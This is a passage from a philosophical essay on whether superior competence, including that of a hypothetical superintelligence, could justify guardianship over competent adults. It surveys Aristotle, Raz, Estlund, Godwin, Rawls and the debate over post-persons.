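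This position is stronger than the comparative test used in the mother's case, because Aristotle requires a far larger lead. He says that among people who are alike and equal, even a man who excels in virtue has no right to rule, with this one exception. On the invented scale, the required lead might be 1,000 points instead of 20. The mother's lead of 30 would give her no authority, and the daughter would be as free as her equally able friend. But a superintelligence that scored 10,000 would have authority over all of them. Someone can therefore hold that adults should never govern one another for their own good and still believe that a superintelligence should govern them all.

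Aristotle concludes that people should obey the outstanding man because he rejects the alternatives of banishing him and ruling him. But he overlooks the possibility that neither side rules the other, as with a mother and her grown daughter. Even in a city, which needs some laws, the outstanding man could advise the people who make them. The absurdity of anyone governing Zeus shows only that Zeus needs no guardian, not that anyone else needs Zeus as a guardian.

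The argument also rests on what others owe the superior person, whereas a guardian's authority is supposed to rest on what the ward needs. Aristotle's superior man is outstanding in virtue, which he takes to include justice, so nobody has to worry about how the man will use his power. A superintelligence is by definition outstanding only in ability, so its superiority gives no such assurance.

### Raz and the reasons one already has

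A modern defender of the comparative test can start from the ward's perspective instead. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the difficulty of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it.

Raz's view centres on the normal justification thesis. It holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The daughter already has reasons to save some money, pay her taxes on time and avoid signing a bad lease. If she would do these things better by treating her mother's instructions as binding, the thesis favours her mother's authority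 over these matters. Raz adds that the instructions should be based on reasons that apply to the daughter, so her mother can't order her to marry well for the sake of the family's standing.

The political philosopher Nikolas Kirby explains in *The Service Conception* (2017) that a legitimate command gives a person a reason to obey it and a reason not to act on considerations against obeying. Raz compares this with a court's judgment, which the parties may not reopen by repeating their earlier arguments.

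Someone can do better by giving up her own judgment, as a simple example shows. Suppose a mother and daughter answer the same hundred questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The mother gets 90 right and the daughter 60, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 42 questions, and the mother will be right about 36 of those. If the daughter always defers to her mother, she ends up with 90 right answers. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at picking which half, she ends up with 75.

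The normal justification thesis doesn't require the person under authority to be incompetent. A good sailor may do better by obeying a superb one. The superior doesn't even have to be *much* better, so without a further condition the thesis would create far more authority than the comparative test would.

Raz also imposes an independence condition: the matter must be one where it is better for the person to comply with her reasons than to decide for herself. Adriana Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates both conditions with a yacht club whose board forbids inflatable water toys in the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board. But if deciding about the rule were an important exercise of a member's autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on that matter, even if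 it judged better than she did.

According to Kirby, Raz thinks autonomous people partly create their own moral world, because their projects, commitments and relationships help determine what is valuable for them. Choosing between college and a job seems to be one of these decisions, as does choosing a husband, but filing a tax return does not. On Raz's view, then, a wise mother might have some authority over her grown daughter's tax return, but she would not have the general authority over her daughter's life that parents have over small children's lives.

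How well this limit holds against a superintelligence depends on how one weighs deciding for oneself against getting a better decision. Kirby notes that autonomy in this sense gives a person a reason to decide for herself, and that other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose deciding for herself about her career is worth 30 points to the daughter. If her mother could improve the decision by 20 points, the daughter should make it herself, but a machine that could improve it by 500 would have authority over it. The independence condition would then protect fewer matters as the capability gap between the would-be ruler and the person ruled grew.

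Placani doubts that people can always weigh the value of deciding well against the value of deciding for oneself. The two may have no common measure, in which case a person can't tell whether the independence condition holds. A large enough gain from better decisions would then not automatically outweigh the daughter's claim. But she couldn't show that her claim outweighs the gain either, so she would be in a weaker position than under the sufficiency test.

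Another obstacle to the comparative test is Raz's 2006 claim that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to those under it. Kirby finds two incompatible views in Raz. The first is that a person is under authority only if she reliably believes that the conditions for it hold, so she still relies on her own judgment when she obeys. The second is that the conditions can hold whether or not she believes they do. Raz needs the second view when he defends governments that promote a good life among citizens who are mistaken about what a good life is.

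Anyone who claims a guardian's authority over adults has to rely on the second view. On the first, a mother has no authority over a daughter who sincerely doubts that obeying would improve her life, and a superintelligence would have none over people who couldn't check its record. Taken strictly, the first view would also deprive a mother of authority over her four-year-old, who can't investigate whether anyone's authority is legitimate, though Raz allows for special circumstances and early childhood is presumably one. The second view is therefore the version of Raz's theory that better fits parents and small children, but it is also more dangerous for adults.

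### Advice and orders

Even if the mother nearly always knows better, her daughter might get the benefit by listening to her, without having to obey her. The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma (2007) makes this objection to Raz in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*. His doctor knows far more about health than he does, so he has good reason to give great weight to her advice to eat more fruit and vegetables. But if that is enough to secure the benefit, he has no self-interested reason to surrender his judgment to hers. Himma points out that many cancer patients compare what their doctors tell them with the latest research, which they would be unlikely to do if they regarded the doctors' word as final.

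Himma concedes that the objection weakens as the gap in competence widens, because someone who can't evaluate expert advice may seriously harm herself by second-guessing it. He adds that if a person knew an authority was always sincere and infallible about her interests, she might be justified in obeying it without weighing its directives herself, however competent she was, unless she was infallible too.

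The daughter's hundred questions show why. If her mother were replaced by a machine that is right 999 times in a thousand, she and the machine would disagree on about 400 of every thousand questions, and she would be right, on average, in fewer than one of those disagreements. Unless she could recognise when she was right, giving the machine's advice its proper weight would be the same in practice as obeying it.

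But Himma is discussing what a person would be wise to accept, and someone can be foolish to refuse without anybody having the right to compel her. The philosopher Stephen Darwall made this point against Raz with the example of a financial expert. A client might do best to follow the expert's every instruction. It wouldn't follow that the expert could demand her obedience, or that she would wrong the expert by selling the wrong shares. Raz could agree to some extent, since, as Placani notes, he later said that his two conditions are not always enough for legitimacy and that other moral considerations may matter. A defender of the comparative test can't agree, because the test treats superior competence as sufficient for authority.

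Thomas Jefferson put the objection more bluntly. He had published doubts about Black people's intelligence, and Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who campaigned against slavery, sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. Jefferson replied in his *Letter to Henri Gregoire* of February 1809 that he had expressed those doubts with great hesitation, and that whatever people's degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights". Although Isaac Newton surpassed others in understanding, Jefferson wrote, "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others".

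Jefferson held hundreds of people in slavery. That October, in a letter to Joel Barlow, he rejected Grégoire's view that race has no bearing on intelligence, so he had not changed his mind about ability. The principle is about what would follow even if his ugly opinion of other people's talents were true, so his hypocrisy doesn't refute it. But his hypocrisy does show how little protection the principle gives when the powerful can accept it and carry on as before.

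Jefferson's remark about Newton does not fully answer the comparative test, for two reasons. First, a lord owns people and uses them for his own ends, whereas a guardian must act for the ward's good, so a defender of the test can agree that Newton was nobody's lord and still ask whether he might have been somebody's guardian. Second, if degree of talent were no measure of rights at all, a four-year-old would have the same right as Newton to run her own life. Jefferson must have been thinking of people who already had enough understanding to manage for themselves.

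### What makes anyone boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do. Doctors also know better than their patients, yet a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The doctor's expertise explains why it would be sensible for the patient to consent.

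An argument from expertise to authority needs a further premise. Estlund considers one in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who favours giving economically literate people more say in politics. The premise is that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Estlund says that deciding whether Catholics had a right to rule would then require deciding whether Catholicism was true. He thinks a claim to expertise can support political authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept it. It need not be acceptable to the crazy or the vicious.

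He argues that proposals to give educated voters more power fail this requirement. Education may well improve political judgment, but educated people might also share biases that cancel the improvement, and someone can reasonably suspect this even if it is false.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". This has some force in politics, where a single law has to cover everyone and people who disagree with it must obey somebody. It has much less force in the daughter's case, because she and her mother don't need a common decision about where the daughter will work, so neither has to be in charge.

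Another defender of rule by the knowledgeable, the philosopher Jason Brennan, denies committing the fallacy. In an article that Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan argues that he doesn't need to claim that expertise gives anyone authority, only that incompetent people should not have power over others. That may be a good reason to keep someone off a jury, but it doesn't support guardianship over an adult who runs her own life badly, because she is not exercising power over anyone else.

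Estlund's question shows that the comparative test lacks a premise, but a further premise might still fill the gap. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that he didn't mean the question rhetorically and that legitimate bosses can exist. Raz's thesis is one attempt to supply the premise. Estlund's requirement of reasonable acceptance is also weakest in the case Aristotle imagined. Reasonable people dispute the wisdom of economists and popes, but they might all come to agree that a superintelligence judged better than they did. Even if no one doubted its judgment, a good reason to take its advice would still be different from a right to give orders.

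### Godwin's challenge

Hardly anyone asks what entitles parents to give their children orders. The usual explanation is that children lack abilities that adults have. Samantha Godwin, a legal scholar, argued in 2020 that this explanation can't justify the line people actually draw between children and adults.

In her central case, Infected Foot, two patients aged twelve and forty-two arrive at a hospital with the same infection. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both say that they recognise the risk and would rather take it than lose the foot. The doctor questions them and finds that both can handle basic numbers, understand what death means, and know that life with a prosthetic foot is fairly normal. Neither has unusual athletic or professional reasons for wanting to keep the foot. The doctor tells both patients that they are choosing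 poorly, but tells the older one that the choice is the patient's own to make and the younger one that the doctor need not respect it, because it comes from a child.

If a hundred patients refused amputation, as the adult and the child do, about fifty would die, compared with one if they all had it. The doctor therefore has a strong reason to interfere, and it is equally strong in both cases. Both patients gave the same reason for the same choice, so the adult has not used any ability that the child lacks. He may be better at other things, such as managing money, but Godwin asks why that should count here.

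She offers her own account of how ability bears on paternalism. In her example, three townspeople will develop diabetes unless they eat less sugar, and an official can order them to change their diet and ban shops from selling them sweets. The first refuses to believe that diet affects diabetes. The second accepts the evidence and agrees to change, but can't resist temptation. The third accepts the evidence and gives up sugar unaided. Coercing the third would humiliate her and achieve nothing, so her abilities remove the official's reason to interfere. The same is true of ordering the second to change her diet, since she has already agreed to, but she isn't immune to the ban, because she can't resist sweets on her own. On this account, a person's abilities protect her from interference only where they secure the benefit that others would have forced on her. Adults therefore have no general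 immunity, and one who can't keep to a diet is as open to interference as a child with the same difficulty.

One response is that adults on average manage better than children in most matters, nobody can test everyone for everything, and the law has to set a threshold. Godwin replies that people often have much better information than a date of birth. The doctor has just questioned both patients. Governments examine drivers one at a time, and courts hold hearings before they appoint a guardian for an adult.

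Her other reply is more troubling for defenders of a threshold. Suppose adults score 60 on average and twelve-year-olds 40. If that 20-point lead entitles adults to overrule twelve-year-olds, then a group that averages 80 may overrule ordinary adults. The obvious answer is that differences stop mattering above the average ability of people at the age of majority. But Godwin says that anyone who gives this answer must explain why that level is the morally important one. Saying that adults are above it and children below doesn't explain this, because the level was supposed to justify treating them differently.

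Appealing to parents' special duties doesn't help either. Godwin argues that such duties determine at most who should look after a child, not when anyone may overrule the child. If the duties end at eighteen, that also needs explaining.

Godwin wants the same reasons for or against interference to apply to everybody, and she does not recommend rule by the gifted. She suspects that the main harm in paternalism is the anguish and humiliation of having someone deliberately override one's will, and that people give this too little weight when the victim is a child. She would still allow some interference with people of any age, such as taking a gun from someone who is about to commit suicide.

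Infected Foot is a good objection to drawing the line by age, but a defender of the sufficiency test can accept it. If the twelve-year-old understands and weighs the facts as well as the adult does, he has reached the threshold for this decision and may refuse the operation. Hein and colleagues' results make such a boy less far-fetched than he may seem. An English court would probably still overrule him, as the Court of Appeal was prepared to do with the sixteen-year-old in *Re W*. The comparative test also treats the two patients alike, but if the doctor is a much better judge than either of them, it lets her amputate in both cases even if the patient refuses.

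Godwin's argument about superior groups is harder to answer because it applies to any threshold supported only by the fact that most adults pass it. It also applies to Schöne-Seifert's ordinary person standard. A group that scored 80 could ask what entitles ordinary people to shape their own lives, and the fact that they are ordinary would be a weak answer.

### Two conditions instead of one

Estlund (2019) returned to the comparison with children in a draft, *Epistocratic Paternalism*. He uses "paternalism" more broadly than Dworkin does, to cover interference that prevents a person's moral mistakes as well as harm to her own interests. He thinks that preventing mistakes is often not enough to justify interfering, but he makes exceptions where a person falls below some threshold of competence and interference would avoid serious error to a sufficient degree. He calls this the competence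 gap proviso but warns that the name is misleading, because being even better at choosing than "a quite competent agent" doesn't by itself justify interfering with that agent's choices.

The published chapter of 2021, also called *Epistocratic Paternalism*, contains a shorter version: if one person's competence is low enough, and the other would do enough better by taking over, taking over is plausibly justified. Made into a strict requirement, this is the combined test. A guardian has authority over a person only if

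1. the person's competence is below the threshold, and
2. the guardian would do enough better than the person.

The table keeps the earlier figures of 50 for the threshold and 20 for the lead.

| Ward and would-be guardian | Ward's competence | Guardian's competence | Sufficiency test | Comparative test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small child and parent | 10 | 90 | Authority | Authority | Authority |
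| Ordinary adult and brilliant parent | 60 | 90 | No authority | Authority | No authority |
| Twelve-year-old and less able parent | 55 | 52 | No authority | No authority | No authority |
| Ordinary adult and superintelligence | 60 | 10,000 | No authority | Authority | No authority |

Every test would free the twelve-year-old from her parent's authority, though almost any legal system would leave her parent in charge. Any child who is abler than a competent parent must be competent herself, so ability can't explain why she is still a minor. The fourteen-year-old boy who scored 40, and whose guardian scored 45, is still below the threshold. The combined test would deny that guardian authority over him but allow it to someone abler, such as an aunt who scored 70.

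Among human beings, the second condition is useful because it stops people from taking charge of someone who is struggling when they would hardly do any better. But a superintelligence would always satisfy it. No human being scores more than 100, so the machine leads everyone by at least 9,900 points. Raising the required lead from 20 to 1,000, as Aristotle's position suggests, would disqualify every human guardian but not the machine.

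Even if Estlund's second condition concerns results and not ability, a superintelligence would almost certainly meet it over the course of the daughter's life. It couldn't do much to improve a single small decision, such as her choice between two films. But authority over her would cover her decisions for years, and a superintelligence could presumably find better plans for her work, health and money than she would.

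The results in the two human cases in the middle of the table depend on who is available as a guardian. If a superintelligence were available to everyone, there would always be a guardian who would do enough better, so the second condition would always hold and the combined test would give the same result as the sufficiency test for every human being. At a threshold of 50, the daughter is free. At 70, she is a ward but her mother, who scores 90, is not, and at 101 every human being is a ward.

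Estlund suggests that political rule may need a stricter test than this because it can be one-sided. When citizens vote for a law that makes them all wear helmets, nobody gains a power over others that they don't have over him. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, Estlund complains that rule by the wise leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected" to others, whereas a voter who loses one decision may win the next. People may therefore have a stronger right against one-sided rule than against paternalism as such, and a reason that justifies paternalism need not justify one-sided rule. Estlund raises this only as a possibility. But low competence can sometimes justify one-sided rule, as it does when parents rule small children.

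Someone who wants a superintelligence to govern human beings for their own good can therefore accept both of Estlund's conditions and argue that the threshold is too low, without defending the comparative test. In the 2019 draft, Estlund treats rule by the wise this way, as a system with an unusually high threshold for the right to vote. He asks what justifies the conventional threshold but not a significantly higher one, and leaves the question open. Anyone who wants to keep the daughter's threshold at 50 has to explain why 50 is enough, and the explanation can't be that nobody around her scores much higher.

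## Why ability above the threshold is said not to count

The daughter scores 60 on the invented scale, and the threshold is 50. She would become a ward again if an accident brought her down to 49, but she would be no freer than she is now if years of study brought her up to 100. The philosopher Stan Husi, whose argument Gray (2020) reports in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, objects to this kind of asymmetry, in which losing some ability makes an enormous difference and gaining the same amount makes none. He thinks nobody has given a good enough reason for it.

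Husi was writing about moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and a higher status than another if it matters more. Philosophers have argued far more about moral status than about when guardianship should end, but many also place a threshold on a scale of mental ability, so defenders of the sufficiency test can borrow their replies.

### Why not count the rest?

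Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for his work on animals, drew attention to a problem with the claim, often made, that human beings matter more than animals because human minds are more capable. Human minds also differ in ability. Arneson (1999) explains in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* that if greater ability puts a human being above a chimpanzee, it should also put a brilliant human being above a dull one. Singer's solution is to count the similar interests of all animals equally, so that a rat's toothache matters as much as an equally painful human one. This doesn't help a defender of the sufficiency test, because two people's interests can count equally while one has authority over the other. For example, a four-year-old's toothache already matters as much as her mother's, but her mother still decides when she goes to the dentist.

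Arneson compares a threshold of ability with a morality that ranks tall people above short people and makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. He says such a morality is not incoherent, but if height counts, a much taller person should presumably rank above someone who only just qualifies. Likewise, if an ability level of 50 frees the daughter, her mother, at 90, should be entitled to something more, and a superintelligence, at 10,000, to a great deal more.

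Another objection is that the line is in an arbitrary place. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a recent philosophical paper, treats this as a separate objection. Rawls and others have answered that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between short and tall people. The paper replies that a vague zone has edges too. If it is unclear whether people who score between 45 and 55 are competent, someone still has to explain why 44 is clearly too low. The paper proposes that crossing a threshold should make only a moderate difference, and that any large difference between two beings should come mainly from how far apart they are.

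If Lord Denning was right that parental authority dwindles as the child grows, a mother who can do little more than advise her seventeen-year-old doesn't lose much when the child turns eighteen. But a gradual decline doesn't explain why the change stops at the threshold. If a parent's authority shrinks as the child's competence rises towards a threshold of 50, a critic can ask why a further rise to 90 doesn't begin to give that child authority over people who score 60.

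### Rawls's circle

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, bases equality on what he calls a range property. Everyone within the range has this property equally, although they differ in the ability that places them there. His example is being inside a circle. Points inside the circle may be near the centre or near the edge, but they are all equally inside it.

For Rawls, the relevant range is moral personality, which consists of the capacities for a conception of one's own good and for a sense of justice. He calls the minimum "not at all stringent" and assumes that the overwhelming majority of people meet it. Someone with exceptional impartiality may make a better judge and receive whatever benefits properly go with that office, but she has the same basic liberties as everyone else.

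The circle shows that equality can rest on an ability that people have in different degrees, but not which range of that ability should count. Scoring at least 90 is also a range property, which the mother has and the daughter lacks, and only the superintelligence has the range property of scoring at least 10,000. Arneson complains that Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences within his range and never tries to say where it begins. Rawls admits that "none of this is literally argument" and presents his account as the natural completion of his theory of justice.

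Rawls suggests that people expect differences in ability to matter because they assume rights exist to maximize something, such as total satisfaction. It would then make sense to give different rights to people who could produce or enjoy different amounts of it. Rawls's theory does not maximize anything, so he has no reason to look above the minimum. The comparative test is closer to a maximizing rule, since it gives authority to whoever would do the ward much more good. Rawls's point therefore helps people who already reject maximizing rules, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts them. Arneson thinks it is an advantage of utilitarianism, the best-known maximizing theory, that it needs no threshold between persons and other beings.

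Rawls's range is also too wide to determine when guardianship should end. It includes anyone with the potential for moral personality, even infants, whose rights are normally exercised for them by parents or guardians. A four-year-old can therefore be everyone's equal in Rawls's sense and still be under her mother's authority. The sufficiency test needs a narrower range that includes only people whose abilities have already developed far enough.

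Rawls's range has a lower limit but no upper one, so the picture of a circle is slightly misleading as well. A superintelligence with a conception of its good and a sense of justice would fall within the range, and its arrival would not exclude any human being. Rawls writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice", and human beings could still give it. Elsewhere in the book, however, he describes the normal conditions of justice as ones in which people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. A superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone. Rawls did not design his principle for such a mind, although it could be extended to cover one.

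### Borders and respect

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the use of range properties in *One Another's Equals* (2017). For legal purposes, a town just inside a country's border is as fully in that country as a town in the middle of it. Its distance from the border has no bearing on which country's courts can try a burglar there. So it can be reasonable to ignore differences within a range if, for the purpose in question, all that matters is being inside it. The defence also holds if the range is greatly extended, because the border town would remain fully in the country even if the country acquired vast new territory on its far side.

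Countries settle their borders by treaty and convention, though, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* warns that conventions can entrench prejudice when they are used to decide who matters. Anyone who uses Waldron's comparison still has to say what the competence threshold is for. Waldron was also mainly concerned with equality among human beings, and one view he discusses is the philosopher Hastings Rashdall's racist ranking. Even if no human being stands above another in the way human beings supposedly stand above animals, a machine might still stand above human beings in that way.

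Ian Carter, a political philosopher, proposed in 2011 that the reason for ignoring differences above the minimum is respect. Once a person has the minimum capacities of a moral agent, he argued, respecting her means treating her as opaque. Others should deal with her as an agent without grading how well she reasons. On this view the differences are real, but basing people's rights on them is disrespectful. A bank clerk may check that a customer is an adult, but if he then quizzed her about compound interest before letting her withdraw her savings, he would be treating her like a child, even if she answered every question correctly.

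Someone has to assess a person's abilities at least once to find out whether she meets the minimum. But they can do this without measuring how far she exceeds it, which is roughly how the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* works.

It is harder to explain why respect should begin at the minimum and then stop growing. In *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, Andersson quotes Carter's remark that the underlying abilities are "more fundamental than the range property itself". He also quotes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's statement of the worry that anyone who values a capacity must value a greater capacity even more. By that reasoning, if people earn respect by being agents, better agents seem to earn more.

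The existence of a far superior mind would not refute Carter. Such a mind might know exactly how well each person reasons without asking any questions, but the mother also knows a good deal about her daughter's reasoning. It would be disrespectful for either of them to treat that knowledge as a licence to give orders. Carter's reply is in danger if respect is one value among several, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh respect, just as on Raz's theory it could outweigh the value of deciding for oneself.

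Arneson considers a more modest defence of equality, that people should treat one another as equals because they measure rationality badly and prejudice distorts their judgement. This defence would fail if a machine could measure rationality accurately and without prejudice. Arneson also doubts that it captures all that people mean by equality. He supposes that his own right to live as he chooses counts as much as anyone else's, although nobody disputes that he is less intelligent than many other people.

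Some followers of Kant try to avoid degrees by appealing to a capacity that one either has or lacks, such as the capacity to set oneself a goal. If there were such a capacity, a superintelligence couldn't have more of it than the daughter. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that sets itself only three goals in its life, ten years apart, and each time the goal is to have lunch now. It has the capacity, but hardly anyone would call it a person for that reason. Personhood seems to depend on the ability to set sensible goals at a reasonable pace and in response to complicated reasons, and that ability comes in degrees. The Kantian reply also wouldn't help with guardianship, because a four-year-old already sets herself goals.

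### Doing it well enough

Arneson's example of height suggests a better reply. Suppose height mattered only because everyone had to reach a certain shelf, and anyone six feet tall could reach it. A man two inches shorter would need a two-inch stool, but a six-foot man wouldn't need one, however much taller someone else was.

Competence may work in the same way. A guardian makes up for the ability a ward lacks to run her own life. If running her life takes 50 points of ability and a child has 30, her guardian has to make up the other 20. At 45 the guardian has to make up 5, and from 50 upwards nothing. The need for a guardian falls steadily to zero and cannot fall further. This would explain why ability matters below the threshold and not above it, without requiring a sudden change at the threshold.

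Andersson defends Rawls by arguing that the threshold marks the ability to take part in an activity, namely the social cooperation that gives rise to questions about fair shares. Critics assume that it marks the possession of a large amount of something valuable, in which case a larger amount should be worth more. On Andersson's account, a person who understands the rules and can abide by them is able to take part, and understanding them better wouldn't make her more of a participant.

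Andersson limits his argument to distributive justice, which concerns how people should share the benefits and burdens of cooperation. He thinks a similar argument about the whole of morality would be highly implausible, and he does not apply it to paternalism. But running one's own life is also a particular activity, so the argument might work there too. It also partly meets Godwin's demand for a reason why the level at which adults become free should matter, because it is based on what the activity requires and not on how many people can do it.

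*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that other thresholds have explanations that moral ones seem to lack. Chemistry explains why water freezes at a certain temperature, and an examination board's rules explain why 50% is a pass. The demands of a task can also explain a threshold, but they are less definite. Running one's own life requires paying the rent, keeping promises and seeing a doctor in time, but how often a person may fail at these and still count as managing is partly a judgement of value.

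In his discussion of life plans, Rawls says a rational person will usually stop deliberating before she has found the best plan open to her. She will often settle for a satisfactory plan, one that meets certain minimum conditions, because further thought is not worth the time and effort. So a person can plan her life well enough without planning it as well as possible. But if a superintelligence offered the daughter a better plan without her having to spend time or effort finding it, Rawls's reason for stopping would no longer apply, and it might be irrational of her to ignore the offer. That alone would not give anyone a right to compel her.

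A defender of the comparative test can still object that a guardian's job need not end when the ward can manage, because the guardian may be able to get her much better things than she can get herself. To answer this, the functional reply needs the moral premise that one person may govern another only to make up for something she lacks, not merely to improve on what she can do. Locke and Lord Scarman both held something like this about parents. The premise is plausible, since hardly anyone thinks a brilliant investor may take over a competent neighbour's savings to double them. But it is a premise about authority, and it does not follow from the idea of a range.

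With that premise, this reply holds up better than the others against minds vastly more capable than ours. Carter has to balance respect against the benefits of guardianship, which grow with the guardian's ability. The daughter's need for a guardian does not grow with it, because whether she can manage her life depends on her own abilities and on how difficult her life is. A cleverer neighbour affects that only by making the world harder for her to manage, as the bioethicist Daniel Wikler feared an enhanced majority might do.

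### Whether there is a second threshold

If one threshold separates persons from animals, another might separate persons from something higher. Philosophers discussed this possibility in a debate about enhancement, the use of genetic or other technology to increase human abilities. They call the hypothetical beings above the higher threshold post-persons.

Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that there is unlikely to be a moral status higher than that of persons. As Agar describes his position in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them. Status depends on having this capacity, not on how well one uses it. Increasing someone's practical rationality would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan does not claim that a higher status is impossible,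 but he says he has no reason to be convinced of one until someone describes the threshold for it.

David DeGrazia replied that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012) objects that he gives no reason to reject Buchanan's assumption that all persons have equal status. But DeGrazia's comparison still challenges anyone who is confident about the threshold between animals and persons and dismisses one between persons and post-persons.

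Nicholas Agar develops the case for a higher threshold in more detail, using Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold changes status, whereas a very large improvement above a weak one might, though a moderate one would not. Agar's example of weak thresholds is a language school that places students in introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish by test. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal without this affecting which class they attend, but a much larger improvement would move a student up. If personhood is a weak threshold, all human beings could have equal status and there could still be a higher status than theirs.

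Agar thinks there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and he finds it unlikely that the series stops at human beings when practical reasoning can improve without limit. He compares this with the argument that there is probably intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which extrapolates from a single planet, whereas he extrapolates from three levels of status. He also explains why nobody can describe the next level. If the criterion for it is a way of thinking that persons are incapable of, they cannot fully understand that criterion, much as someone who can't work through Gödel's proof doesn't really understand the proof.

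Three cases are not many, and they may not form the right kind of series. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because she can give and respond to reasons. Each step adds a new capacity, not just more of an existing one. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in existing abilities. But he thinks enhancement could also produce new capacities, just as self-consciousness emerged from simpler animal abilities. Enhanced beings might have a kind of free will that humans only believe they have, and they might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that humans already occupy the top level "too congenial to be true".

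A second, higher threshold would not by itself put anyone below the first. When the language school opens an advanced class, it doesn't send the intermediate students back to the beginners. If the threshold for running one's own life is 50, there might be another at 1,000 for some task that no human can perform. A superintelligence that passed it would be qualified for that task, and the daughter would still be qualified to run her own life.

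### Mattering more and being in charge

McMahan is concerned with a different danger, which he explains in terms of inviolability, people's protection against being sacrificed for someone else's benefit. He thinks most people regard this protection as very strong but not absolute. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if doing so is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. The numbers might change if there were beings whose minds exceeded ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also lived longer and better lives. McMahan finds it not implausible that one could kill an ordinary person to save 900 of these beings, while killing one of them might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

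Agar expects the losses to go further. At present nobody may perform a lethal experiment on an unwilling person, however useful the results, although researchers perform such experiments on monkeys. He fears that post-persons could be justified in using humans in the same way, and concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that such beings are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. He argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013) that even if ordinary people became less immune to harm, the overall distribution of immunity need not be worse.

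McMahan and Agar ask when a higher being may sacrifice a lower one for the benefit of others, whereas a guardian must act for the ward's own good. The claim that superior beings would matter more than we do is separate from the claim that they could rule us for our own good.

Suppose a superintelligence mattered ten times as much as the daughter. Its interests would then outweigh hers if the two conflicted. But when she decides whether to leave college, its interests may not be at stake. If only her welfare is in question, giving the machine's interests more weight, however much, adds nothing to the case for overruling her. So a being could matter more than she does without having any authority over her.

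Authority does not require higher status either. A mother is in charge of her four-year-old, though the two matter equally. Gray reports that Buchanan thought enhanced beings might have the same moral status as ordinary people and still treat them paternalistically, or leave them out of social life as bridge players might leave out people who can only play Go Fish. So even if Buchanan is right that no being has a higher moral status than persons, that is not enough to keep the daughter free.

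If superior beings did matter more, they might be less suitable as guardians. A guardian is supposed to put the ward's interests first in matters that concern the ward. A being entitled to put its own interests first whenever they conflicted with the ward's would have a standing conflict of interest.

Someone who wants to derive authority from higher status could try to adapt a suggestion of Agar's. He offers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person for someone else's benefit. One is that she is capable of practical reason. The other is that no being involved has a higher status than she does, in which case she would lose her protection if post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation, because people already feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to find cures for human diseases. If an adult's protection against paternalism also depended on nobody having a higher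 status than she does, she would lose that too.

Agar's examples don't settle the matter, because carrots and monkeys both have lower status than persons and lack a person's capacity for practical reason. Either difference could explain how people treat them. Separating the two explanations would require a being who is capable enough to be a person but lives alongside something of higher status, and there are no known cases. Guardianship offers a partial comparison. Many competent adults have far wiser parents and still keep their freedom, which suggests that protection against paternalism depends on a person's own abilities, not on how they compare with those of the people around her. But those parents are wiser only within the human range, so the comparison doesn't rule out an exception like Aristotle's for a far larger gap.

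## How the required level rises when life becomes harder to manage

If a guardian's job is to make up for ability that a ward lacks, the daughter's freedom depends on both how able she is and how much ability her life requires. The threshold on the invented scale is 50 because that is the level needed to handle leases, budgets and jobs. If these became much harder, the threshold would rise, and she could fall below it without becoming any less able. That might give someone authority over her, though her mother's wisdom still would not.

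### Wikler's farm and city

Daniel Wikler raised this problem in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the medical term of the time for people with a mild intellectual disability. The law often limited these people's freedom to marry or sign contracts, supposedly for their own good. Wikler asked how people of normal intelligence could defend these limits when gifted people are more capable than they are. If greater intelligence were enough to justify the limits, gifted people could impose similar ones on everyone else.

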